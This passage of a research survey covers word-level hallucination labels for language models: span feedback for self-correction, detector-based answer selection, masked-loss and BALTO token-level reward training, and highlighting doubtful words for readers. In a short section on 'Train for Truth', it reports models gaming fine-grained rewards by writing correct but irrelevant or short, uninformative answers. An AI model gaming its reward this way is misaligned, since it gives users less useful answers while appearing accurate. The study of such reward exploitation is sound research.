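These percentages are all consistent with a test of 236 solutions. If that was the number, token marks led to 47 corrections and paragraph marks to 45, a difference that could easily be chance. The lead for token marks at the first attempt, 27 corrections to 21, is more promising. Even the reference labels led to only 48 corrections, so the main obstacle was probably GPT-4o-mini's limited ability to solve the problems, rather than a lack of information about where its errors were.

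More detailed feedback helped more in an experiment with pictures. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluScope*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B four rounds of feedback on its answers to 733 questions. The counts here are worked out from their percentages:

| Feedback | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 504 (68.8%) |
| A general warning that the answer may be wrong | 563 (76.8%) |
| Marked spans | 569 (77.6%) |
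| Marked spans with error types | 582 (79.4%) |
| Marked spans with types and explanations | 595 (81.2%) |

Marking the spans produced only six more correct answers than the general warning did. Adding types and explanations produced another 26. On a separate test of picture descriptions, however, the general warning raised the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 54.2% to 64.4%, whereas with marked spans the share was 53.1%. A vague warning may lead a model to change things that were right, and marking the spans seems to have prevented that.

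Of these experiments, only the one with mathematics compared small marks with larger ones. The clearest advantage of editing marked words seems to be that it should preserve more correct text than rewriting the whole sentence, but none of the studies tested this. In the bridge example, a test would check whether "412 metres long" is still there after the traffic figure is corrected.

A detector can also reduce errors when it is used to choose between answers. For 450 prompts, Niu and colleagues took one answer from Llama-2-7B and one from Mistral-7B. Choosing at random gave a hallucinated answer 52.4% of the time. Choosing the answer with fewer detected hallucinated spans lowered the rate to 41.1%. Accepting only answers with no detected spans lowered it to 19.3%, but left 122 prompts without an answer.

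This detector was trained on span labels, but choosing an answer made little use of them. Whenever at least one answer had no detected span, both methods picked such an answer. For the other 122 prompts, every answer had a detected span. The rates therefore imply that almost every answer chosen for those prompts was hallucinated, even though the first method picked the one with fewer spans. That method's choices may have contained fewer errors each, but the measure doesn't count errors within an answer. A good response-level detector would probably have avoided hallucinated answers just as well.

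### Training on the faulty words alone

Ordinary training raises the probability of every word in an example, including any that the source doesn't support. With word-level labels, the training program can leave those words out of the error measure:

loss = −Σ *m*ₜ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *m*ₜ is 0 for an unsupported word and 1 for any other. The model still learns from the rest of the sentence.

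Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained systems this way on XSum's news summaries, using an automatic detector to choose which words to ignore. The resulting summaries had fewer factual errors than those from ordinary training or from a method that discarded whole training examples. This is early evidence that ignoring individual words works better than discarding whole examples, though the systems were much weaker than current ones.

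Reinforcement learning can use labels in a similar way. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave a model separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, which worked better than one preference score for the whole answer. The factual reward applied to sentences, so the study, though often cited in support of fine-grained feedback, doesn't show that word-level labels work better than sentence-level ones.

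BALTO, from Li and colleagues, goes down to individual tokens. An AI judge checks each claim and marks the smallest faulty part it can isolate. If there are *N*⁻ hallucinated tokens and *N*⁺ tokens in supported claims, training assigns these values:

- −1 to each hallucinated token
- *N*⁻/*N*⁺ to each token in a supported claim
- 0 to every other token

If each word of the bridge answer is one token, the seven hallucinated words get −1 each, and the 13 words in the claims about the designer and the length get 7/13 each (about 0.54). "It opened in" and "and" get 0. The positive and negative values add up to zero, so training shifts probability towards the supported content without discouraging the answer as a whole. Penalties alone could teach the model to write less. A fixed bonus for every supported word could teach it to pad its answers with safe facts, which is also why BALTO gives no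 bonus to an answer without errors.

Response-level training would instead give all 24 words the same value. If the answer scored below average, training would make "designed by Ruth Okafor" less likely along with "1937". Over many attempts, these unwanted changes should partly cancel, because the designer's name also appears in better answers. Word-level labels therefore help mainly by removing noise, which can make training faster and steadier.

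Li and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that BALTO's updates vary less than response-level ones if four times the average of (*N*⁻)² is smaller than the number of tokens in an answer, where *N*⁻ is the number of hallucinated tokens. If every answer to their financial questions had the average share of hallucinated tokens, 2.77%, the guarantee would apply only to answers shorter than about 326 tokens. BALTO's updates may still vary less on longer answers, but the proof doesn't establish this.

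Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with BALTO, a token-level method, and tested each on three sets of questions. In all six comparisons, BALTO was more faithful than both response-level methods and other token-level methods. On average, it scored 3.1 points higher than the best alternative on faithfulness, and 2.7 points higher on a measure that also rewards informative answers. Since it also outperformed other token-level methods, some of the gain must come from how it balances rewards and penalties rather than from the labels themselves.

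*Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a training method that rewards corrections instead of penalizing errors. Probes flag possibly hallucinated spans about entities, the model in training attempts to correct them, and it receives a reward based on how good the correction appears. The reward program uses the activations of the original model, Gemma 3 12B, rather than those of the model in training, which presumably makes it harder for the model to gain rewards by changing its activations without improving its answers.

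More detailed feedback doesn't always work better. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives each answer a single yes-or-no reward for correctness, and attributes its success to judging the response as a whole. When the reward was instead the percentage of claims that retrieved documents did not contradict, the model learned to write correct but less relevant statements, and it did worse on a general test of helpfulness. The yes-or-no reward had a similar weakness, because the model could earn it with short, uninformative answers if training did too little to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

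That result is weaker evidence against word-level labels than it may seem, because a percentage of correct claims is still one number for the whole answer, and the training never applied it to particular words. The study shows that a simple verdict can be harder to exploit than a detailed score, while BALTO's results concern which words should receive the reward. Comparing the two methods directly on the same model would be more useful than either result alone.

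### Highlighting doubtful words for readers

Fluent errors are easy to miss. In a 2026 Radboud University study of chatbot fluency, most readers missed the false statements. A chatbot could help by highlighting the words that a detector flags as doubtful.

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), participants used a language model to research and compare products, and often relied on its answers when they were wrong. When colours marked the less certain information, participants noticed considerably more of the mistakes and made more accurate decisions.

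The benefit of highlighting depends on which tokens are highlighted. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers complete tasks with AI-written code. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when they saw highlights on the tokens that a separate model predicted programmers would change. Highlighting the tokens to which the code-writing model had assigned the lowest probability was no better than highlighting nothing. This result is consistent with token probability's low score on HalluWord, although code is very different from answers about pictures.

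Highlights can also make readers trust errors that aren't marked. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when only some false news headlines carried warnings, people were more likely to believe the false headlines without one. Highlights in a chatbot's answers could have the same effect. The detector that Niu and colleagues trained found about half of the hallucinated text in RAGTruth, so a reader who assumed unmarked words were correct would accept the other half. About 44% of the text it flagged was not hallucinated, and readers who notice many false alarms may start to ignore the highlights.

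Marking supported facts carries a related risk. In *HoT* (2025), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues had models highlight the facts in a question that their answers relied on. The highlights helped people recognize correct answers faster, but also made them more likely to believe wrong ones.

None of these experiments compared marked words with marked sentences. Readers might sometimes do better with marked sentences. If the whole third sentence of the bridge answer were highlighted, a reader would probably recheck the length as well as the traffic figure. That would take longer, but the reader could catch an error that the detector had missed, such as "412 metres".
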